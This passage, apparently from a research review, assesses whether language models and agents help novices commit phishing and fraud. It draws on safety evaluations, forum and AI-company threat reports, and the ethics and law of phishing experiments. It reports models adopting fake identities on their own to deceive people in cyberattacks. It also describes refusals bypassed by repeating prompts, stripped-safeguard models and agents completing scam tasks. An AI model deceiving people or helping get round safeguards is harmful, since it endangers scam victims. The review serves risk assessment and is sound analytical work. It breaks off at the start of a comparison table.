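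Novices and organised groups may still gain unequally. An explanation of how companies approve payments gets the same score whether it goes to a beginner who needs it or to a gang that already knows it. A detailed technical answer could also score highly but be too difficult for a beginner to use.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model can score badly because it refuses to help or because it can't give a useful answer, and the average score doesn't separate the two. Suppose a strong model refuses nine requests in ten, scoring 1 each time, and gives a level 5 answer to the tenth, while a weak model always gives a level 2 answer. The strong model averages 1.4 and the weak one 2, so the weak model looks more helpful. But an offender willing to ask repeatedly would be much better off with the strong one.

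The institute's blog post argues that safeguards, not capabilities, determine the risk, because larger and newer models didn't score higher. But the newer models may have scored no higher only because they refuse more. The two models stripped of their safeguards were fairly small, so the tests don't show how much a leading model would help if its safeguards failed. Researchers could test leading models with the safety classifiers switched off, as Hong and colleagues did, or at least report refusals separately from the quality of the answers.

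For some purposes, it makes sense to count refusals in the results. A beginner who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a crime will get refusals too, so the tests are reasonable evidence of what this person gets with little effort. They are weaker evidence about someone who persists, because the prompts were fixed in advance and couldn't be adapted to the model's answers. Even repeating a prompt can get past a refusal. In one case, the same model refused a prompt on one run and gave technical details on another.

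The fixed prompts could also overstate how much help a beginner would get. Experts helped refine them, and they covered every stage of the crime in order. Someone with no experience of fraud might overlook many of those stages.

The share of good answers also differs from the share of offenders who get help. At a rate of 22.5%, a sequence of 12 prompts to a stripped model would produce an average of 2.7 answers at level 4 or above. Whether those answers are enough depends on which stages they cover. One excellent answer about a stage that had stopped the attacker could matter more than 11 mediocre ones about stages the attacker could already complete.

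### A baseline that nobody measured

Trials with a search-only arm measure what people can do without a model, but nobody in the fraud tests searched the web for the same information. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on experts' intuition about what would be easy to find, and recommend a comparison with real searches. Experts may overestimate what a beginner can find, since they know the right terms and can recognise a useful page. If so, an answer an expert rates no better than a search could still save a beginner hours. The scales also don't measure how much faster a chatbot is than a search that finds the same information.

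The researchers have narrowed their conclusions. The abstract on the institute's research page describes a "standard web search baseline" and calls current risks from text-generating models relatively minimal. A revised abstract replaces that baseline with expert judgement and instead describes the *uplift from providing information* as relatively minimal, unless someone makes an extensive effort to get around the safeguards. The revised claim fits the evidence much better, because a model could add little information about romance scams and still be very useful for translating messages, as models are in scam compounds.

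The researchers list other limits. They tested only three crimes, only basic ways of getting around safeguards, and only text, although much of the AI-related fraud that people report involves fake images or video. The newest models they tested came out in 2025, and the developers have released stronger ones since.

Outsiders can't easily check the scoring because the team shares the prompts and detailed scoring rules only with verified researchers. This is understandable for a test about crime, but *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether models will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, released its code, transcripts and coding sheets.

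### Models that act

The fraud tests also left out agents, which are AI systems that can operate software and take a series of actions on their own. A model that gives poor advice about fraud may still be able to carry out parts of a fraud itself.

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested five agents that operate phone apps, intercepting the final action to prevent harm. The agents completed between 46% and 68% of the online fraud and scam tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was very unhelpful in the institute's tests, completed 48%. The two sets of tests measure different things, but the contrast shows that a low score for advice doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to act.

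The fraud tasks were often simple, such as sending a message or posting contact details. Completing one required only operating the app correctly, whether or not anyone believed the message. Most beginners can already send messages from a phone, so they would gain mainly from being able to send many more.

Agents may also deceive people without being asked to. According to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026), a UK government agency said that models from two leading companies had adopted fake identities on their own and deceived people in recent cyberattacks. A test that grades written answers can't detect this behaviour, though the behaviour isn't evidence of uplift for novices.

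### Building the fake website

Coding agents could help the many beginners who can't build a website to collect a victim's password. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested whether agents could copy a real website for someone who doesn't program.

The researchers gave each agent a picture of the site and a plain-language request to copy it, with a false but harmless-sounding reason. They tried five versions of the request and let the agents run commands without human approval. If an agent printed its code in the chat instead of creating files, the researchers told it to create them. They did not correct the code, even when a small change would have made it work, because a beginner might not have known how to fix it.

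A site counted as a success if it ran without errors on the researchers' own computer. The paper describes 40 agents and 200 attempts, but its main table lists 37 agents, which would make 185 attempts. The totals below come from that table:

| Model family | Models | Sites that ran | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5 | 23 of 25 | 18% to 25% |
| GPT | 5 | 18 of 25 | 27% to 100% |
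| Grok | 5 | 18 of 25 | 0% to 25% |
| Claude | 5 | 17 of 25 | 17% to 23% |
| Qwen | 5 | 5 of 25 | 31% |
| Mistral | 4 | 1 of 20 | 31% |
| Llama and Nova | 8 | 0 of 40 | no working sites |

Of the 185 sites, 82 (44%) ran, and nine models succeeded on all five attempts. No model averaged more than about 15 minutes of processing time, and the highest reported cost was $1.70. That could be a large saving for a beginner who would otherwise have to learn web programming.

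The similarity scores are harder to interpret. The researchers compared screenshots pixel by pixel, then rescaled the results so that the closest copy scored 100% and the least similar scored 0%. A score of 100% means only that no other copy came closer. Three GPT models scored above 90%, while no model outside the GPT family scored above 31%. But a page with the right logo and login box in slightly different places could score badly and still fool someone. No recipients saw the sites, so the study didn't measure which ones were convincing enough.

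The paper also contradicts itself about refusals, first saying that no model refused and later that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 did. The later statement is more likely to be right, since Opus 4.5 produced hardly any output and neither model produced a working site. Most of the other failures seem to have come from difficulty with the programming tools, so open-weight models without strong safeguards weren't necessarily useful to a beginner here.

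The researchers ran the sites themselves, and no novice took part. A beginner would also have to install the programming tools, notice when something had gone wrong and explain the problem to the agent, then put the site online under a plausible address, store the stolen passwords and keep the site up long enough to use it. Modern agents might help with these steps, but the study didn't test that.

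Even without an agent, a beginner who can't program can sometimes buy a finished site, so an agent might save them some money and the trouble of finding a seller. The gain could be much larger for copying the login page of one small company, which nobody sells ready-made. A trial could measure the gain by asking novices to get a given login page working online, with or without a coding agent, and letting both groups use templates and website builders.

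## How low-skilled offenders use language models

In experiments, researchers choose the task, supply the model and usually pay people to try, whereas real offenders decide for themselves whether a model is worth the trouble. Evidence on their behaviour comes mainly from underground forums, where offenders discuss their methods, and from AI companies, which investigate accounts and ban them. Judging by the forums, most beginners get little out of language models, but the companies describe low-skilled people using them for increasingly serious attacks.

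### What forum members write

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge database of over 100 million posts from hacking and fraud forums. They searched it for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

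The 100 million posts are therefore the whole database, not the amount of evidence about AI. Many of the 97,895 threads probably have little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt". The bigger problem for social engineering is that a language model picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads (81%) that the researchers selected for reading. It was told to look for "vibe coding", which means creating software by describing it in plain language. Only the other 600 came from random or topic-based samples, so the study's evidence is much stronger on programming than on phishing.

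Forum posts suggest that AI mostly helps people who already have some programming skill. Experienced members used chatbots instead of web searches and cheat sheets. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next, and they usually did better with ready-made scripts, which are cheap or free on the forums.

Hughes and colleagues also found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise for crime. Most threads about these products were requests for free access or speculation about the future. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, Google similarly found that Xanthorox, which its sellers describe as a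 custom-built AI, ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

The safeguards of ordinary chatbots also became harder to get around. After late 2024, members complained that most methods stopped working within a week. Some switched to models they could run themselves, but these were slower and generally much worse. A determined person could still get past the safeguards, but Hughes and colleagues think the extra effort discouraged beginners and made large-scale use harder.

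In a later analysis, the researchers extended the data to July 2026. By then, coding with Claude had become common on the forums, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Several members announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

### Where AI did help

Hughes and colleagues say their data offers little direct insight into corporate or consumer fraud, which they think more professional groups carry out. The closest activities on the forums are romance scams and "eWhoring", in which people use ready-made pictures and videos to fake sexual conversations for money. Members used AI to talk to more people at once, to make individual conversations more convincing and to get fake accounts past identity checks.

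Members reported mixed results. One said that a complicated question would expose an automated account. Another, who was hardly a novice, said that answering messages with a cloned voice helped people trust him. He had been selling this kind of content for some time and had spent money on a computer and software.

Members also thought that AI was making scams harder, because some potential victims had turned to chatbots for romance and others had become suspicious of anything that looked automated. Some therefore recommended slower, more personal conversations with fewer people. If they are right, language models could improve a beginner's messages while making all scams less effective. A trial that compares assisted and unaided novices at a single moment would measure only the first effect.

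In its summary of the research, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh gives the message to industry as "don't panic yet". The title fits hacking better than phishing. In the paper, Hughes and colleagues say AI has had a far larger role in routine work, including writing convincing phishing emails and conversations, than in the technical side of crime.

They also argue that if beginners were making real gains, members would be selling tools, sharing guides and boasting on the forums. This argument is good for malware but weaker for phishing emails, because anyone can ask a chatbot for one, which leaves little to sell or explain. Success may also reduce discussion. The paper reports that threads about writing web articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and the researchers think this may be because the methods had started to work. However, that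 decline followed a burst of discussion, and the researchers found no such burst for most criminal uses.

A second forum study supports the same conclusion. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counted AI terms in nine communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum. Only 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments (0.30%) contained one, and 62% of these were in the hacking community. The communities about exploiting banks and laundering money together had eight.

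The 0.30% figure makes AI look rarer than it is, because the count starts in February 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT, and the search terms don't seem to include the word "AI" on its own. None of the nine communities is specifically about phishing. AI hardly comes up in discussions of laundering, but this is weak evidence about phishing, since a model that writes text has little obvious use in laundering. Sundriyal and colleagues say their results weaken the strongest claims that AI opens fraud to everyone. But they can't tell whether AI is of little use in the later stages of fraud, hasn't spread there yet, or just isn't discussed on forums.

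### What AI companies see

The most detailed company evidence comes from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact.

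The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also saw more people of low and middling skill using Claude during live attacks, not just to prepare for them. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. They conclude from this that the people who get the most uplift from AI aren't necessarily more skilled than the others.

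That conclusion goes beyond the data. The score measures how worrying an account's activity is, not how much more the person achieved than they would have without Claude. As in the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests, a beginner who gained a new ability could get the same score as an expert who didn't need help.

The choice of accounts could also make skill look less important than it is. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail about the person's methods. A beginner who asked for a phishing email, was refused and gave up would leave very little detail. If the analysis leaves out most such people, the remaining low-skilled users will look more capable than low-skilled users in general.

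We can also learn little about scammers from the accounts, because Anthropic had banned these accounts under its rules on cyberattacks, and 80% of them had misused Claude Code, a programming tool. Guru and colleagues found that phishing fell by 8.6% from the first half of the year to the second, and that spear phishing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk users. The fall doesn't show that scammers were losing interest in AI, because someone who only wants help with an email doesn't need a programming tool and could use any chatbot.

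In February 2026, OpenAI described a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to other scammers. The network mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets. It also asked for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer, and had the model produce a fake bar association card. A beginner would find it hard to imitate a foreign lawyer unaided, so this is one of the more plausible examples of uplift in social engineering. But OpenAI doesn't say how experienced these scammers were or how they had worked before using ChatGPT.

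The same report describes a fake dating service that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers' own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded, and that AI-written content alone wasn't decisive. If so, a beginner who had good messages but couldn't reach suitable people would gain much less.

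OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network, whose members used ChatGPT to write job advertisements for "chatters", offering flights, meals and visas, and to write and translate messages to victims. Some also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and OpenAI saw signs of forced labour. These uses match what scam-compound workers told interviewers. The workers may well have been novices when they arrived, but they worked within an organisation, so any uplift they got could differ from that of a beginner working alone.

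Google Threat Intelligence Group makes the strongest claim about beginners. It reports that the market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025, lowering the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. The growing number of products shows that sellers expect customers, but Hughes and colleagues found few customers who said the products worked. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported productivity gains in reconnaissance and social engineering, but these sound more like time savings for existing attackers than new abilities for novices.

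### Why the two pictures differ

Forum data over-represents people who post often. On Dread, 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments, while the other 91% typically contributed twice and were active for less than a day. Beginners who can get answers from a chatbot may also never join a forum, so the data could miss the ones AI helps most. Hughes and colleagues think this is less of a problem because newcomers join for company as well as information. But they acknowledge that they can't see private groups and that many people may have moved to Discord or Telegram.

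Each company's reports cover only the accounts it detected on its own service. An offender who asks for a "friendly reminder about an unpaid invoice" may never attract attention, and one who runs an open model on their own computer can't appear in the data. Companies also have reasons to publish striking cases, which show that their models are powerful and their investigators are doing their job.

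These biases could produce both pictures from the same facts. Imagine that 1,000 beginners try to run scams with a chatbot, and 950 fail while 50 succeed. Someone reading the forums would mostly see complaints, while a company that investigated its most harmful accounts would mostly see the 50. Neither would know how many of the 50 would have succeeded without the chatbot. If none would have, the uplift is 5 percentage points and there are 50 new scammers. If 45 would have, the uplift is half a percentage point.

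### What would count as evidence of uplift

Crime statistics avoid some of these biases because they start with victims. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, so AI is part of some serious crimes. But the figures don't show whether the offenders were beginners, or whether they would have stolen less without AI. Hughes and colleagues cite a comparison by Luu and Samuel that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before, but many other things changed over the same period, including the price of cryptocurrency.

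Even if AI caused a rise in victims, the total wouldn't show which scammers it had helped. Suppose 1,000 scammers each deceive 10 people a year, for a total of 10,000 victims. The total would rise to 11,000 if AI brought in 200 beginners who each deceived five people, or if it brought in no beginners and helped the existing scammers deceive 10% more people.

Counting first-time offenders would help separate these cases. If AI is bringing beginners into fraud, their share of arrests should rise more for scams that depend on writing than for crimes such as copying bank cards at cash machines. This would take years, because arrests come long after the crime and many offenders live in countries that rarely prosecute them. The number of first-time offenders could also rise without any uplift for novices. Hughes and colleagues found growing fear on the forums about losing programming jobs to AI,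 and they warn that layoffs could push skilled developers into crime.

It would be more direct evidence if groups known for poor messages began sending better ones. OpenAI says that scammers use ChatGPT to sound "less obviously non-native", and its investigators can see some of what scammers paste in. Where a scammer asked ChatGPT to polish a draft, raters could compare the two versions without knowing which was which. For translations, the comparison would again be with ordinary translation software. These comparisons would show how much the model improved the wording, but not how many more people fell for the scam. Better wording may not even help a group that wrote badly on purpose to filter out sceptical people.

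Scams in smaller languages could provide another test. Suppose reports of text-based scams rise from 100 to 130 per 100,000 people in English-speaking countries, and from 20 to 60 in Finland. At the English-speaking rate of growth, Finland would have reached only 26, so something else must explain the other 34. Better translation by language models would be a plausible explanation. But scammers might also have hired Finnish speakers or moved on from English-speaking countries they had already targeted heavily, and the figures wouldn't show whether the scammers were lone beginners or syndicates.

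The best evidence would probably come from cases where offenders suddenly lose access to a model. If a group's messages get fewer replies after a ban, while those of similar groups don't, the model was probably helping. One company can't easily measure this alone, because OpenAI sees the drafts while a messaging service sees the replies. But OpenAI's July investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, so the two kinds of company already share some information. The test would tend to understate the model's effect, since a banned group can switch to another chatbot within hours. Measuring the effect on novices would also require separating new workers from experienced ones.

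## Ethical and legal limits on live experiments

In the ideal trial, paid novices would send deceptive messages to people who don't expect them. Warning the recipients would spoil the test by putting them on guard, but saying nothing means deceiving people who never agreed to take part. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz call ethics and accuracy "contradictory forces". They consider an experiment ethical if it exposes participants to no risk, and accurate if researchers can defend its success rate as neither an upper nor a lower bound on that of a real attack.

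Markus Jakobsson argues in The EDU Ledger's *university sets lure to find depths of online security threats* that asking people whether a scammer has ever fooled them doesn't work because victims feel a stigma. *Why and how to perform fraud experiments* (Jakobsson, Finn and Johnson, 2008) lists the alternatives as laboratory experiments and naturalistic ones, which test people in their ordinary lives.

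### The Indiana experiment

A naturalistic phishing experiment at Indiana University in 2005 drew reactions from around the country, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Phishing experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (2005). *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) describes how the researchers collected data on students' friendships from social network sites and sent emails that seemed to come from a friend. The emails linked to a site outside the university that asked for a university username and password. Of the students who got these emails, 72% entered valid details, compared with 16% when the sender was an invented stranger with a university address. The university's own login service checked the passwords, and the researchers stored none of them.

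The university's ethics board helped design the study, which didn't ask participants for consent. Of the 1,731 people included, 921 received phishing emails and the other 810 were students whose addresses the researchers used as false senders. Some of these students heard from confused friends and at first assumed they had a computer virus. The researchers acknowledge that some may have changed their passwords or installed antivirus software needlessly. One student told the Indiana Daily Student, in *students go phishing for user info* (2005), that she felt "kind of used" because the university had made her friends think she had let in viruses.

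The campus support centre received 30 complaints, and seven people asked to be excluded from the study. Most of the 440 posts on the project's blog were supportive, but the early ones were mostly furious, and some people wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. The complaints may understate the distress, because nobody who posted admitted to falling for the email, and people who felt ashamed may have kept quiet. Outsiders also insulted students who had complained, and the researchers closed the blog after three days.

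A novice trial could prevent some of this harm by banning impersonation of real people. But the ban would remove one of an attacker's best tactics. The Indiana emails were so effective because they appeared to come from a friend. The ban would also hide any uplift from a model that helps a novice imitate someone's style.

### When an ethics board can waive consent

US universities judge such studies under the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists four conditions for waiving consent or leaving part of it out:

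- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights and welfare
- researchers couldn't practicably do the research without the waiver
- participants get a full explanation afterwards whenever possible

If a study uses identifiable private information, the current federal text also requires that the researchers be unable to do the work without the identifying details.

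A harmless phishing email can plausibly meet the first condition, because the rule's benchmark is the risk of daily life, and most people with an email account already receive real phishing. A week of affectionate messages from someone posing as a friend is much harder to defend.

The practicability condition is more open to dispute. The blog post *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (kc, 2009) points out that researchers could measure how much consent changes behaviour instead of assuming that it ruins the experiment. Even if people who know about a study are more careful, the result would still be a useful minimum estimate of how vulnerable they are.

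That is a good argument for studies of vulnerability, but it doesn't apply to studies of uplift. If extra caution mainly helps people notice clumsy messages, it can lower both groups' success rates and still exaggerate the difference between them, as in the sorting tests.

Finn and Jakobsson (2007), in *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*, questioned whether researchers should tell participants about the experiment afterwards. They argued that the test does no harm as long as the researchers protect any information they receive, whereas learning about it might. They also noted that the federal rules call for debriefing only "when appropriate". At Indiana, the angry posts did follow the debriefing message, but the message presumably relieved the students who thought they had a virus.

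The blog post replies that the argument defeats itself, because it uses people's likely anger at the deception as a reason to deceive them completely. Some universities require debriefing. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) makes it mandatory after deception and requires it to cover how and why the researchers deceived people. Finn also came to support debriefing. In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), he and David Resnik argued that phishing experiments can be ethical if researchers minimise risks, protect privacy, let people opt out before the study begins and debrief them afterwards.

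In a trial with several arms, the debriefing would have to wait until every novice had finished, since the first recipients debriefed would warn the others. The delay is a minor problem if the novices send one email each, but a serious one if some recipients spend weeks confiding in a fictitious person.

### What researchers do instead

Many employers already send fake phishing emails to their staff, so researchers can study a test that people would have faced anyway. Czybik and colleagues did this at TU Braunschweig, working with the university's data protection office, security team and administration. The emails reach people's work inboxes while they are busy with other things. But an employer's permission isn't employees' consent, and staff may fear that a click will count against them. Researchers can reduce that fear by giving the employer only group totals.

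Employers can also refuse to take part. Two of the three organisations lined up for IBM's test withdrew because they expected the emails to work too well. If this is common, published tests probably understate how well phishing works. In a novice trial, an employer might approve the unaided novices' clumsy emails but reject the assisted group's convincing ones, which would bias the comparison. The employer should therefore agree to general rules for the emails before anyone writes them.

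Heiding and colleagues gave volunteers only a partial description of the study. People signed up for targeted marketing emails and learned about the phishing later. This gives them a choice, although not a fully informed one, but it also makes them expect an email. A longer wait before the test might reduce that problem. The blog post suggests that people would probably change their behaviour if they knew it was being studied for the next hour, but might not if the study lasted a year. For example, researchers could ask volunteers in January to accept a test at some point before December, and many would stop looking out for it as the year went on.

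In role-play, participants sort a fictional inbox or say what they would do with a message, so it involves the least deception. It also provides the weakest evidence of what they would really do, because they have nothing to lose by answering wrongly.

Awareness training seems the best setting for a trial of phishing emails because it offers thousands of recipients under realistic conditions. A trial of long conversations would need volunteers, since few employers could justify having a stranger befriend their staff for a month.

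### Fraud, hacking and personal data

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) write in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that approval from an ethics board doesn't make a study legal, though many academics assume it does. They took up the question when they planned a study of online age checks and found that fraud law was a bigger obstacle than hacking law.

The broadest US offence is wire fraud. Prosecutors must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property if it succeeded. A test that records only a click shouldn't meet the last requirement. But the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property, so a novice who talked an employee into revealing a company's plans would create more legal risk, even if nobody profited. Xiao and colleagues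 therefore advise researchers to design studies that never obtain anything of value.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation intending to gain money or property, or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of one. Researchers who discard everything they collect intend neither gain nor loss, but a novice paid a bonus for each recipient deceived would gain money by lying. A court might well find nothing dishonest in an approved experiment. Paying novices based on raters' judgments of their work would avoid the question, though it would also weaken their incentive to fool real people. EU countries largely define fraud in their own criminal codes, so a trial in several of them would need separate legal advice in each.

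Using a captured password could break laws against unauthorised access to computer systems, including the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the national laws required by a 2013 EU directive. The Indiana researchers avoided this problem by having the university check the passwords. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced a policy of not bringing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but Xiao and colleagues point out that fraud law remains a risk.

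Spear phishing also requires personal information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people even if it is already public. Researchers need a legal basis for building profiles. They must also normally tell people that they have collected their information, no later than the first message if they use it to contact them. Read literally, this rule would require a phishing email to include a privacy notice. The GDPR allows an exception when informing people would seriously impair the aims of the research, but researchers must then protect them in other ways. UK law has similar rules. Profiles may also reveal someone's health, religion or politics, which get stricter protection, so an automated tool that collects whatever it finds can create legal problems that its operator did not intend.

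Impersonating a real company could also lead to a trademark dispute. Czybik and colleagues used invented organisations, while the Starbucks emails in Heiding's first experiment had a disclaimer in the footer that they weren't from Starbucks. Both solutions make the attack less realistic, because a familiar brand is an obvious choice for a beginner.

The companies that provide language models also prohibit their use for phishing. Breaking a website's terms usually leads to a civil dispute at worst, and Xiao and colleagues note that recoverable damages are typically close to zero. The practical danger for a trial is that the company bans the researchers' accounts partway through, leaving the assisted group without a model. Researchers would need written permission or a model they can run themselves.

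Permission from the target removes most of the legal risk under fraud and hacking laws, but an employer can permit a test only on its own systems. It can't authorise novices to contact employees on their personal phones, copy another company's login page or break an email provider's rules.

### Paying people to deceive

Professional testers accept legal and emotional risks as part of their work, but a novice may not understand them. Xiao and colleagues point out that a tenured professor can take legal risks that would be reckless for a student on a visa. A trial with novices would probably recruit many students, so the researchers and their university should take on legal responsibility as far as the law allows.

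The novices may also feel guilty about fooling someone, or discover that they enjoy it. Some will leave the study better at deception. Researchers could spare the novices some guilt by telling them that the recipients are simulated, but they would then be deceiving the novices as well as the recipients.

Safeguards can reduce the danger to recipients, but each removes part of a real attack:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the trial can no longer measure |
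|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every message before it goes out | Threats, cruel stories and impersonation of real people | The effect of blocked messages and of instant replies |
| Researchers run the mail server and the fake login page | Novices keeping passwords or a working scam site | Whether novices could build or buy these themselves |
| Novices get prepared facts about recipients | Novices searching through strangers' private lives | Skill at choosing and researching a target |
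| Novices never learn who fell for the message | Embarrassment or blackmail | Learning from success and failure |

Reviewing messages before they are sent can distort the measured uplift considerably. Suppose unaided novices deceive 10% of recipients and assisted novices would deceive 20%. Reviewers block a fifth of the assisted novices' messages as too upsetting, and these would have deceived 40% of their recipients. The remaining messages deceive 15%. The measured uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 5 if researchers exclude the blocked messages, and to 2 if they count them as failures. Researchers should report how many messages reviewers blocked in each arm, and could ask raters to judge the blocked ones.

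The safest design would separate the novices from the recipients entirely. The novices would write messages in supervised sessions, and the researchers would send those messages weeks later as part of an employer's awareness programme. This works for single emails, but it can't test whether a chatbot helps a novice when the recipient writes back with a question.

### How far each measure is from a real loss

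No ethical trial can let novices steal money, so every live experiment measures a proxy outcome. The proxies that researchers use can be ranked roughly by how much would still have to happen before the victim lost anything, starting with the closest:

| Proxy outcome | What would still have to happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a valid password | The attacker logs in, passes any further checks and finds something to steal | Someone has to check the password safely |
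| Complying with a harmless request | The victim agrees to something costly | People do small favours easily |
| Clicking a link | The victim enters a password, or the page installs malware | Some people click out of curiosity and then stop |
| Replying | The victim stays in the conversation and then complies | A reply may be a joke or a refusal |
| Saying they would click | The victim does it in real life | People misjudge or misreport their own behaviour |
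| Expert ratings of the message | A real recipient finds it convincing | Experts aren't the targets |

The actions a target might take have no fixed order of severity. Installing an unfamiliar app for someone can be more dangerous than entering a password on an account with strong additional checks, and in a romance scam a warm reply may matter more than a click.

Security companies disagree about whether clicks or passwords matter more. In Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026), John Wilson of the security company Fortra calls the click rate the most important measure of training, because one click can install malware. That priority is reasonable for a company defending itself, but a beginner without malware gains nothing from the click alone.

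Click rates are also a poor guide to how many people give up their passwords. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) describes Fortra's benchmark, which covers 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. Of these recipients, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, or about 37 passwords per 100 clicks. In data from the security company NCC Group, about half of those who clicked submitted a password, but only a third did in health and food, and nearly all did in transport. At those rates, a 12% click rate could mean that anywhere from 4% to almost 12% of recipients gave up a password.

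### What 2.47 million simulated attacks add

The 2.47 million simulated attacks mentioned at the start come from the security training company Pistachio, which sent them to 1,288 organisations. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* bases its findings on the 648 organisations with a full year of data, which had 123,692 users. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) reports that the analysis of changes over time used 354,962 simulations.

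Between the six-month and 12-month stages, clicks fell by 27% and credential leaks by 41%, so leaks per click fell by about a fifth. A study that counted only clicks would have missed part of the improvement. The comparison is loose because the groups at the two stages overlapped but weren't identical, and people received fewer tests at the later stage.

The report's departmental figures are the shares of people who clicked or leaked credentials at least once in a year. In construction, these were 41.31% and 16.47%. Such shares can be much higher than the rate per email. For example, someone with a 5% chance of clicking on each email has about a 40% chance of clicking at least once in ten emails. A novice trial that allowed repeated attempts would need to report rates both per message and per person, or the group that sent more messages could appear more persuasive.

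Click rates also depend heavily on the email. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Security staff had rated the 19 templates with the NIST Phish Scale, which is based on how many warning signs an email contains and how well its subject fits the recipient's work. The click rate was 7.0% for easy-to-spot emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Training made almost no difference, as 10.5% of trained staff and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked.

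The 8-point gap between easy and hard emails is as large as the uplift in the earlier sample-size example, though its exact size is uncertain because it comes from only 19 templates. If a chatbot leads novices to choose subjects that fit the recipient's work, the resulting gain is part of the chatbot's help. But if researchers assign the subjects and the assisted group happens to get better ones, they will measure uplift that doesn't exist. It would be better to let all the novices choose their subjects, then have raters who don't know who used a model score the emails on the Phish Scale. The scores would suggest how much of the uplift comes from the choice of subject.

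### How a proxy can inflate or hide uplift

A model could raise the click rate without getting the attacker any more passwords. The training company CyberPilot found that emails appealing to curiosity got more clicks, but the people who clicked were less likely to submit data. Suppose 10% of recipients click on emails from unaided novices, and half of those who click enter a password. With a chatbot suggesting emails that arouse curiosity, 20% click, but only a quarter of them enter a password. The click rate doubles, while the share of recipients who give up a password stays at 5%.

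Conversely, a trial can miss uplift when the model helps with a later step. If a coding agent makes a novice's fake login page more convincing, the click rate might stay at 10% while the rate of password entry rises from 5% to 8%. A trial that counted only clicks would find no uplift. A trial would also find none if the researchers supplied the login page to all participants as a safeguard, whatever outcome they counted.

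Security software causes a simpler error. It opens links automatically, and Rozema and Davis mention this as a source of false clicks. Suppose the true click rates are 4% for unaided novices and 8% for assisted ones, and software opens the link in 5% of all messages. The recorded rates would be about 9% and 13%. The difference hardly changes, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4. If the software checks suspicious-looking emails more often, it could even give the unaided novices the higher recorded rate.

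Reporting also matters because one early report can cut an attack short. In Rozema and Davis's study, half of the employees who reported an email did so within 21 minutes. The first report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the training group. A model that made people slower to report an email could therefore help an attacker even if it didn't change how many would eventually click.

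The best main outcome for a trial of password phishing is probably the share of recipients who enter a valid password, with clicks and reports as secondary outcomes. Measuring password entry requires more recipients because it is rarer than clicking. If about 37% of clickers enter a password, as in Fortra's data, a rise in the click rate from 12% to 20% would raise the password entry rate from about 4.4% to 7.3%. Detecting that increase would take about 1,000 independent recipients per arm, compared with 329 for the increase in clicks.

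## What an assisted novice shows that AI alone does not

In most of the studies described so far, no novice used a language model. The table compares the main ones, starting with those that had no novices or had novices work without a model.

| Study | Who attacked | Comparison | Did novices use a model? | Outcome | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
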